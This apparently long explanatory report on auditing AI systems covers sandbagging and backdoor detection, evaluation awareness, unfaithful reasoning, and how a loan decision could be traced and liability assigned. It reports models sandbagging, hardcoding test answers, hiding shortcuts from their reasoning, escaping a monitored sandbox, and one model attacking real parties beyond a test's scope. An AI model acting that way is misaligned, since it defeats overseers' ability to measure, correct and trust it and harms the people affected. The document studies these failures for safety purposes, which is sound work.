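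Further training worked best. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers give models this training anyway, to remove any sandbagging. An auditor could then measure a model's real abilities without having to decide whether it had been sandbagging.

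The exercise involved only a few models and one team of auditors, so it shows that auditors can fail but not how often. It may also have been easier than a real audit in one way and harder in another. Sandbagging that depends on a password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. But the first team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, where the auditors might have read it.

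### Replacing the auditors with an AI agent

Exercises with human auditors are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again. Researchers at Anthropic therefore had AI agents investigate Marks and colleagues' model, and others have since applied the method to many more faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 14 planted behaviours, each in four models trained in different ways, for 56 models in all. Some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained every model not to confess.

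The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could make ten guesses after each investigation, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models, and 58.0% of the time with the most useful extra tool. With this tool, a second AI model wrote varied opening passages, and the model under audit continued them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. These continuations can reveal things that the model has learned not to mention in conversation.

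The white-box tools, which read or altered the model's activations, did less well than that black-box tool. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

One reason was that the agent often failed to follow up good evidence. For example, some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into the code. One white-box tool detected activity related to the format of programming-competition questions, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have made better use of the tool, and Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the agents available to auditors in December 2026.

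The results also varied with how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. They don't know which group is most like a future leading model with a real fault. A fault planted through narrow training, as theirs were, may leave clearer traces in a model than one that emerges gradually, in which case even the lower figure could be too high for real faults.

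### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, partly because some of the strongest attacks on a model need white-box access. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Auditors can be more confident in a model that withstands these attacks than in one that has withstood only guesses. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can also bring out dormant abilities that no prompt has revealed. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased.

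The sandbagging exercise supports the argument about fine-tuning, since training recovered abilities that prompting did not reliably bring out. AuditBench gives weaker support for examining a model's internals, but it doesn't show that auditors can do without white-box access. Auditors who have that access can still use every black-box tool.

"Black-box" access can also include more than an ordinary customer gets. Some of AuditBench's best black-box tools let the auditor write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format, which a normal chat window doesn't allow. An auditor with only a customer's account would have been closer to the 35.5% success rate than to the 58.0%. A company that says it gave its auditor black-box access should specify which of these things the auditor could do.

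### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Even an auditor with unlimited access to the finished model faces a theoretical limit on what they can find. A backdoor is a flaw that somebody hides in a system to exploit later. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals.

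A dishonest builder can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who has only black-box access. Such an auditor can query the classifier but, with a realistic amount of computing power, cannot find a single input on which it differs from the honest version. The builder holds a secret key and can use it to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures are possible, and much of internet security relies on the same assumption.

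The second result is that, for certain simple kinds of network, no efficient test can show whether a model has a backdoor, even when the auditor has a complete description of the network and its training data. The proof needs stronger assumptions than the first result does. It assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. One of these problems is closely related to problems that cryptographers use to design codes.

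The second proof does not cover the large models that run chatbots, and both proofs concern deliberate sabotage rather than accidental faults. The proofs matter most when the auditor does not trust the developer. No auditor can guarantee finding every backdoor by examining a finished model, however good the access. To rule one out, the auditor would need evidence about how the developer trained the model, which is one reason the upper AI Assurance Levels involve following training runs as they happen.

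### When a model recognises the test

Even a model that nobody has sabotaged can defeat an audit by behaving differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The clues OpenAI lists include artificial data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. More capable models are better at spotting these clues, so a new generation of models may recognise tests that the previous one did not.

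UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

This changes what an auditor can infer from a clean result. If the auditor in the first example discarded 96% of the 3,000 runs because the model might have behaved better than usual, only 120 would remain. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%, or 25,000 failures a day at a million daily requests. This is a deliberately harsh reading, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour.

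The remaining 120 runs might not be reliable either, because the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Auditors may also learn less than they hope from reading a model's reasoning, because the model can leave out whatever it can work out without writing. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it.

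In another experiment, AISI tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

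### Do models behave better in tests?

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing models' awareness of being evaluated made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding it made such behaviour less common. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task on which models often cheat and added a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls this work very tentative, as it took a few days and covered a single task.

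A larger study at OpenAI found the reverse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points in a test of whether models respect warnings.

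This seems to be because models often misunderstood what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially.

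An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks. The test may still help compare models, since those that did better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use. But a ranking doesn't show how often a model will fail, which a company needs to know to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

Bad behaviour in a test is usually easier to interpret than good behaviour. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

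Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation to find out why. The model frequently argued, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe nothing is real. A model that can convince itself of that during a test may be able to do the same in real use.

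Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Counting attacks can't settle this, because either cause would reduce their number.

Looking inside the model might help. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which try to identify what a model's activations represent, to examine records of its own automated audits of Mythos 5.2. The tools linked awareness of a test to a definite choice by the model in 43% of the records, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An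 auditor with access to the activations could try to find out by suppressing the signs of awareness, repeating the test and reporting the difference. I think this would add at least as much to the value of a clean result as any other use of white-box access.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Eastland reported that David Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". In a September 2026 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks attacked METR's independence rather than its methods, saying it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A critic could also make a serious case against the methods.

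Evaluators report a danger when a model misbehaves in a test, and when it behaves well they warn that it may have recognised the test or hidden its abilities. On this view no result could count in the model's favour, whereas scientists make claims that evidence could refute. Evaluators would also always have a reason to ask for more access and money. They cannot say how often their verdicts are wrong, though the maker of a medical test is expected to know how many cases it misses and how many healthy people it flags. When AISI tried to measure something similar for sandbagging, its auditors did worse than chance.

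Much of this is fair as a criticism of audits that declare a model safe, but it is less fair to the research. AISI designed its exercise to test whether detection methods worked, published the failure and released the models so that others could try. Evidence can also refute the suspicion that models behave differently in tests. peralice found hardly any effect in Fable 5.1, and Hsu and Arnesen found an effect in the direction most people did not expect.

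Individual findings of misconduct are even better supported. AISI reported that Mythos 5 had attacked people outside the test, and Anthropic, which had every reason to dispute this, examined the records and agreed. A critic can question whether the incident shows how the model behaves elsewhere, but not that the test exposed real misconduct.

According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent evaluations. This shows that governments want evaluations, but not that the evaluations are accurate. Evaluators could answer critics better by publishing, with each report that finds no faults, how often the same team and methods had found planted faults of the same kind and how often they had raised false alarms about sound models.

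## Can a decision be traced to its causes and its training data?

Tests can show how often an AI system fails, but someone harmed by a single decision usually wants to know what caused it. Suppose a bank uses a language-model agent to decide loan applications. The agent reads Ana's application form and covering letter, requests her credit report, looks up the bank's lending policy and refuses the loan. It writes that her debts are too high for her income. Ana suspects the real reason is a sentence in her letter about volunteering at a Hindu temple.

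An investigator would have four separate questions to answer:

- Which model ran, and with what settings?
- What inputs did it receive?
- Which internal steps led from those inputs to the refusal?
- Which training examples shaped the model's response?

With good records, an auditor can almost completely answer the questions about the model and its inputs. For a large model, nobody can yet fully answer the questions about what caused a decision and which training data influenced it. A bank could therefore truthfully call its decisions traceable, meaning that it can retrieve the file for each one, even if it can't explain any of them.

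### What the bank has to keep

A usable log of Ana's case would contain the exact text that went into the model. This includes the bank's standing instructions, the form and letter, the passages of lending policy that the agent found, and the credit report as it stood that day. A link to the credit report is not enough, because the report may change by next month. The log would also list each action the agent took, the model's reply, and any reasoning the model wrote before replying.

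A model's name does not reliably identify which version ran, because a developer can update a model and keep the name. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's file, is more reliable because changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash. A bank that rents its model over the internet never holds the file, so the developer has to supply the hash. Someone also has to keep a copy of the model, or investigators will be unable to query it, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face.

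Hashes can also protect the log. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, anybody who changes an old entry has to change every later entry too. If the bank sent the latest hash to an outsider every day, it could not change earlier entries unnoticed. It could still write a false entry in the first place, or leave one out.

### Why running it again may give a different answer

Giving the same model the same inputs is the natural way to check the log, but it often fails to reproduce the original output even when the log is accurate. One reason is randomness in how the model picks words. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word.

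Outputs can still vary at zero temperature, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a large model does billions of such sums, and a tiny difference can change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely. The rest of the text may then change too.

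The order of the sums varies because a server handles customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the work. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies changes in server load as the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying outputs. The wording of Ana's refusal could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

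Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools, reports on its page *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Software that does the sums in the same order whatever the batch size made all the runs match, but used about 34% more computing. A bank could reasonably accept that for loan decisions, though it would also have to record the software version and the random numbers.

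Without such software, one rerun is weak evidence about the log, but many reruns can show how typical the decision was. If the agent refuses Ana in 990 of 1,000 runs, refusal was typical of the model. If it refuses her in 520, the decision was close to a coin toss, and the explanation that her debts were too high leaves out the large role of chance.

### Proving which model ran

Ana may not want to rely on the bank's or the developer's word. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly while keeping some of the numbers secret. The developer would first publish a commitment to its weights, which is much like a hash of them. With each decision, it would supply a proof that those weights produced this output from this input. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, and a developer that had secretly substituted a cheaper model could not realistically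 produce a valid one.

Producing these proofs takes far more computing than running the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. A mortgage applicant could wait that long, but the delay would be harder to accept if an agent called a much larger model hundreds of times for one application.

Secure hardware is faster. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a hash of the area's contents and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. Anyone who relies on the signature has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break these protections, sometimes by tampering with the machine itself.

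Either method can also verify a test result. An auditor could have the processor run 10,000 sample loan applications through the model and sign the score together with the model's hash. If the same hash appears in the attestation for Ana's refusal, the bank used the model that passed the test. This would improve on audits in which the auditor has to take the company's word for which version its customers use.

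But the signature would not show why the model refused Ana. It certifies that a machine did the model's calculations correctly, which can be true even if the model is unfair. It also would not show that the credit report was accurate, or that the auditor's 10,000 applications included anyone like Ana.

### Does the written reasoning reveal the reason?

An investigator would naturally start with any reasoning the model wrote out before it answered. To test how much this reasoning can be trusted, researchers have asked models a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

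Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether a model's reasoning acknowledges the hints that change its answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people, and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

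These percentages depend on what the researcher counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The choice of text to examine also seems to matter. In a cruder keyword search, words acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A bank that kept only its letter to Ana might therefore lose most of these acknowledgments.

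In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to Ana's case than exam questions with planted hints. They had seven models decide up to 2,500 invented loan applications, in pairs that differed in a single respect. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other, and it never gave religion as a reason.

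Some decisions in an experiment like this will flip by chance, but those flips should be about equally common in each direction, so Arcuschin and colleagues compared the number of flips each way. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals in 2,500. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. Two other models favoured applications written in a formal tone, and they usually didn't mention the tone either.

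The direction of the religious effect gives Ana little support, and an average over 2,500 applications would not settle her case anyway. An investigator could learn more by taking Ana's own file, removing the sentence about the temple and running both versions several hundred times. If the agent refused 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the sentence made a large difference to her chances, whatever reasoning the agent gave. This test needs only black-box access, but it depends on the records because it requires the original inputs and the original model. Removing the sentence might also make the letter shorter or less friendly, so a careful investigator would replace it with a neutral one.

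The investigator also has to think of the right factor to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step by using another model to generate candidate factors from a few applications. Their method caught 34 of 40 biases that they had planted by secretly instructing a model, but it could not have caught a bias based on a factor that neither a person nor a model had proposed.

The same problem arises with the documents an agent reads. The bank might ask the agent to list the sources it relied on, as many research tools now do. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors in such a list. The agent can leave out a document that influenced its answer, or list one that did not. If Ana's agent cites the lending policy but would have refused her without reading it, the citation does not explain the refusal. Both errors have to count, because scoring only omissions would reward an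 agent that listed every document it had opened.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that hint tests are too harsh. A model's calculation involves a vast number of small influences, and any readable account must omit most of them, so an account that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than false.

They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they adjusted the model's weights until it had unlearned one step of the reasoning, then checked again. For one small Llama model, at least half of the reasoning they could examine by unlearning contained a step that mattered to the answer. They also asked models to try again. Within 16 attempts, one small Gemma model had a nearly 90% chance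 of mentioning the professor's hint at least once. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata.

This is a fair correction to the view that written reasoning plays no part in the decision. It helps Ana less than it helps a researcher, because the bank's log contains one attempt rather than 16. Her debts may have been a step in the decision, while the sentence about the temple changed the outcome. For someone challenging the decision, the factor left out of the reasoning could be the only one that matters.

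Training can make a model more likely to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which means earning a good score without properly doing the task. Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

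*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. In a comparable run without visible reasoning to penalise, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. This was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

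A bank could easily repeat Google's accident on purpose. If it penalised its agent for mentioning religion, the logs would probably mention religion less, but the decisions might stay the same. Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, according to the passage of its report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. An auditor should ask whether the bank and its supplier have also avoided such training.

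Companies also have a financial reason to keep written reasoning short. The Russian business magazine Инк describes OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning could sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model would be easier to monitor but would use more computing power, which would noticeably raise costs for a bank with millions of requests.

### Looking at the calculation itself

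An investigator with white-box access can examine a model's calculation instead of the model's description of it. Each number inside a large model usually serves many unrelated purposes, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a second set of components to imitate parts of a model using "features", which are active only occasionally and often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or rhyming words. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which produces an attribution graph for a given prompt. The graph shows which features influenced which others as the model produced a particular word.

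*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines the strength of each link in the graph as A = a × w, where a is how active the first feature is and w is the weight of its connection to the next one. Suppose that in Ana's case a feature for heavy debt has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards the word "refuse", so it contributes 1.2. A feature for steady income, with an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.3, contributes −0.9. A large contribution from a feature for religion would be a serious warning, even if religion did not appear in the written reasoning.

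In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". They confirmed this by replacing the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

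The researchers also found that the model gave a misleading account of how it reached an answer. They asked it to calculate the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and mentioned that a person had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, although its written steps went from the cosine to the answer.

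Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they recovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graph describes an imitation that does not match the original model exactly, and nobody can interpret the "error" terms that make up the difference. The graph also takes as given which earlier words the model attended to, so in the cosine example it could not explain why the model attended to the suggested answer at all. An investigator would want to know much the same about the sentence in Ana's letter.

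A loan decision would probably be harder to trace than an answer about a state capital. Each graph explains one word of output, but the agent may have written a thousand words and consulted several documents before it refused Ana. Lindsey and colleagues also had a good idea of what they were looking for in the cosine example. Attribution graphs can therefore support or weaken a specific suspicion about why the agent refused Ana, but failing to find religion in a graph would not prove that it played no part in the bank's decision.

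### When two explanations disagree

An investigator who tries several methods may get conflicting answers even when every method works perfectly. Suppose the agent's rule was to refuse anyone with high debts or a missed payment, and Ana had both.

Suppose an AI system refuses an application that shows high debts and a missed payment, either of which is enough for a refusal. One common method removes a factor and checks whether the decision changes. Removing either factor alone leaves the refusal in place, so this method gives neither any importance. A different method starts from a spotless application and adds one factor at a time. Adding either factor leads to a refusal, so each looks fully responsible. A third method averages over every order in which the factors could be added, and gives each of them half the credit.

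These answers are all correct. The first means that fixing one problem would not have got Ana the loan, and the second means that either problem alone was enough to lose it. A bank could choose whichever method gave the most convenient answer, so an auditor should require the bank to name its method before it sees the results.

Methods can also disagree because they replace a deleted fact with different values. Deleting Ana's income might mean setting it to zero or to the average applicant's income, and her income could look harmful under one choice and irrelevant under the other. Some methods don't measure causes at all. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. A probe might find Ana's religion in the activations only because the model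 had read the letter.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model meant to be easier to explain. It passes its calculation through a layer of concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, just before it chooses each word. The concepts' contributions add up exactly, so an investigator can see how much each one counted and can turn a concept down to see what happens. The team reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

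This design is promising for a lender, although a model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards and the results come from the company selling the idea. The sums are exact only from the concept layer onwards, so if a concept such as "unreliable borrower" counted heavily against Ana, the investigator would still have to find out why the model applied it to her. Some of the model's calculation also goes through a channel that has no named concepts.

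### Where did the model learn it?

If the investigator establishes that the temple sentence affected Ana's chances, the bank would want to know where the model learned to react to it, partly so it could ask the developer to fix the cause. The source might be a collection of old loan decisions, a set of web forums or a few thousand examples that the developer wrote.

Outsiders usually can't even get a list of candidates, because developers tend to describe their training data only by type. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for example, mentions "vetted instruction tuning data" and a curated set of solutions to mathematics problems. The bank could not tell from such descriptions whether the model was trained on lending records. The developer may also know less than one would expect, because its data may include web pages that have since vanished, copies of copies, and text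 written by other models. If the bank trained the model further on its own past decisions, the bank and the developer each hold only part of the training history.

Good provenance records would give each document's source and date, the filters it passed through, and when it was used in training. Developers have to record this from the beginning, because nobody can reconstruct it from the finished weights.

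### Estimating a document's influence

Complete records would show what the model was trained on, but not which documents affected its decision about Ana. The direct way to test a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see whether it still refuses her. Testing each of a billion documents this way would take a billion training runs.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Write L(a) for the model's loss on Ana's refusal, which is high when the model finds the refusal unlikely. The estimated change in that loss from removing a training document z is:

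change in L(a) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on document z would change if each weight increased slightly, which shows the direction in which the document pushed the weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would move without the document. The other gradient, ∇L(a), converts that movement into an effect on Ana's refusal. The T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. A positive result means the refusal would have been less likely without the document.

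A model with a single weight shows how the estimate works and why it is only approximate. Suppose the model learns the average of 2, 4, 6 and 12 by minimising half the squared error. Its weight settles at 6. The gradient for the number 12 is 6 − 12 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 12 would move the weight by −6/4, or −1.5. The weight would actually move by −2, to 4, the average of the remaining numbers.

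That error almost disappears with millions of examples, but large models introduce worse ones. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of a smooth loss function, whereas developers usually stop earlier and train in several stages on different data. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

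The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 8 billion weights would need a table with 64 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation of the table to study models with up to 52 billion weights. They still had to calculate a gradient for each training passage they considered. Searching the whole training set this way would have taken too much computation, so they filtered the passages first. Any important passage that the filter missed would not appear in the results.

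They found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so Ana is unlikely to get a simple answer. If a thousand web pages repeat the same stereotype, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might change the decision. The investigator would have to estimate the effect of the whole group, and the formula becomes less reliable as the group gets larger.

### Matching text and testing for membership

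Searching for matching words takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a response from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds passages that appear word for word in the training data, usually within seconds. It can do this because the institute publishes the data.

A match shows that the model could have copied a phrase, which is useful in a dispute over plagiarism or a false quotation. It doesn't show that the document caused the output, and the tool's developers warn against reading it that way. The sentence "your debts are too high for your income" probably appears on thousands of websites, all of which may have had nothing to do with Ana's refusal. A table of old loan decisions could have taught the model to refuse people like Ana, even if it shares no phrases with the letter she received. Steerling-8B can also retrieve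 training text similar to what lies behind an output, but this similarity doesn't prove that the text caused the output either.

When the developer keeps its data secret, outsiders sometimes try a membership test, which uses the model's behaviour to guess whether it was trained on a given document. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than other text. But they also predict clichés and standard legal wording well, and most documents appear in training too few times to leave a clear trace. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that the tests barely beat random guessing in most settings.

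A weak test adds very little to what an investigator already believed. If it flags 60% of documents that were in the training data and 50% of those that were not, a positive result raises a 50% probability that a document was in the data to only about 55%.

Data owners can get stronger evidence that a model trained on their files by planting random text in them beforehand, as Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A credit agency, for instance, could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random and hide it in its files. If a model had not trained on those files, there would be a one-in-1,000 chance that it would assign the hidden string a higher probability than the other 999. Such a result would therefore be good evidence that the model had trained on the agency's files, but not that the files had influenced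 any loan decision.

### Proving what went into training

A developer could let outsiders check its account of the training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer keep a transcript of training that includes the data in order, the code and regular snapshots of the weights, and commit to these with hashes. A verifier would then choose some stretches of training, rerun each from one snapshot and check that the result matches the next snapshot.

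The verifier doesn't have to repeat all of the training. If the developer had faked 1% of the stretches and the verifier chose 300 at random, there would be a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. Rounding makes training vary slightly from run to run, as it does when the bank reruns Ana's application, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches. A dishonest developer might be able to use that tolerance to hide a small amount of extra data. The verifier also needs access to the data and a lot of computing power, so the leading developers are unlikely to offer this check to every customer. A government or a trusted auditor could do it once on behalf of all customers.

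Even with a perfect transcript, the bank would know only what the model had learned from. The investigator would still need influence estimates or a retrained model to connect any of that data to Ana's case.

| Question about Ana's refusal | What can an investigator establish today? | With what access? | What must somebody record in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model and settings ran? | The exact version, if the records are sound. Secure hardware can confirm it, as can cryptographic proofs for smaller models | The bank's and developer's logs, or an attestation; no need to see the weights | A hash of the weights, the settings, the software version and any random numbers |
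| What inputs did it receive? | The full text and the results of every search, but not whether they were true | The bank's logs | Instructions, documents as they stood that day, and the agent's actions, in a log that reveals tampering |
| Which internal steps produced the refusal? | Whether changing a suspected factor changes the odds of refusal, and sometimes fragments of the mechanism | Black-box access for reruns; white-box access for attribution graphs | The inputs, any written reasoning and a working copy of the model |
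| Which training examples shaped it? | Word-for-word matches and rough estimates of influence where the data are available; very little where they are secret | The training data for matches; the weights as well for influence estimates | Each document's source and place in training, the code, and snapshots of the weights |

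## Who is liable when a decision cannot be traced?

An untraceable decision can harm someone's health as well as deny them a loan. Suppose Marek goes to an emergency department with pain in his jaw and upper back. Triage software, which uses patients' symptoms to recommend how urgently to treat them, rates him low priority. A nurse follows the recommendation and sends him home, where he has a heart attack that permanently damages his heart. The software's maker built it on a language model rented from a larger developer. The logs show which version ran and what input it received, but nobody can establish why it gave Marek that rating.

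To win compensation, a claimant normally has to prove damage, either that the defendant was careless (fault) or that its product was unsafe (defect), and that the fault or defect caused the damage. Marek can prove the damage from his medical records. He also needs evidence that prompt treatment would probably have prevented it. Many courts require this to be more likely than not, so he should succeed on this point if prompt treatment prevents such damage in 70% of patients like him, but he could fail if the figure is only 40%, even if the software is fully understood.

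The missing explanation also makes it harder for Marek to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed him. One bad recommendation doesn't prove a defect, because nurses also send home people who are having heart attacks. If nurses miss 2% of heart attacks and the software misses 1%, a hospital that adopts the software will still send home some patients like him. Even if he finds a defect, such as an update that made the software worse, the maker can reply that the old version might have sent him home too.

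Statistics can sometimes make up for the missing evidence. Suppose the update raised the share of heart attacks that the software misses from 1% to 3%. If the new version misses everyone the old one would have missed, plus others, the update caused two of every three misses, and there is about a 67% chance that it caused Marek's. If the share rose only to 1.5%, the chance is 33% and he would probably lose, even though the update injured people. Running Marek's own record through both versions hundreds of times would give a better estimate for him, but the hospital and the companies hold everything he would need to run that test.

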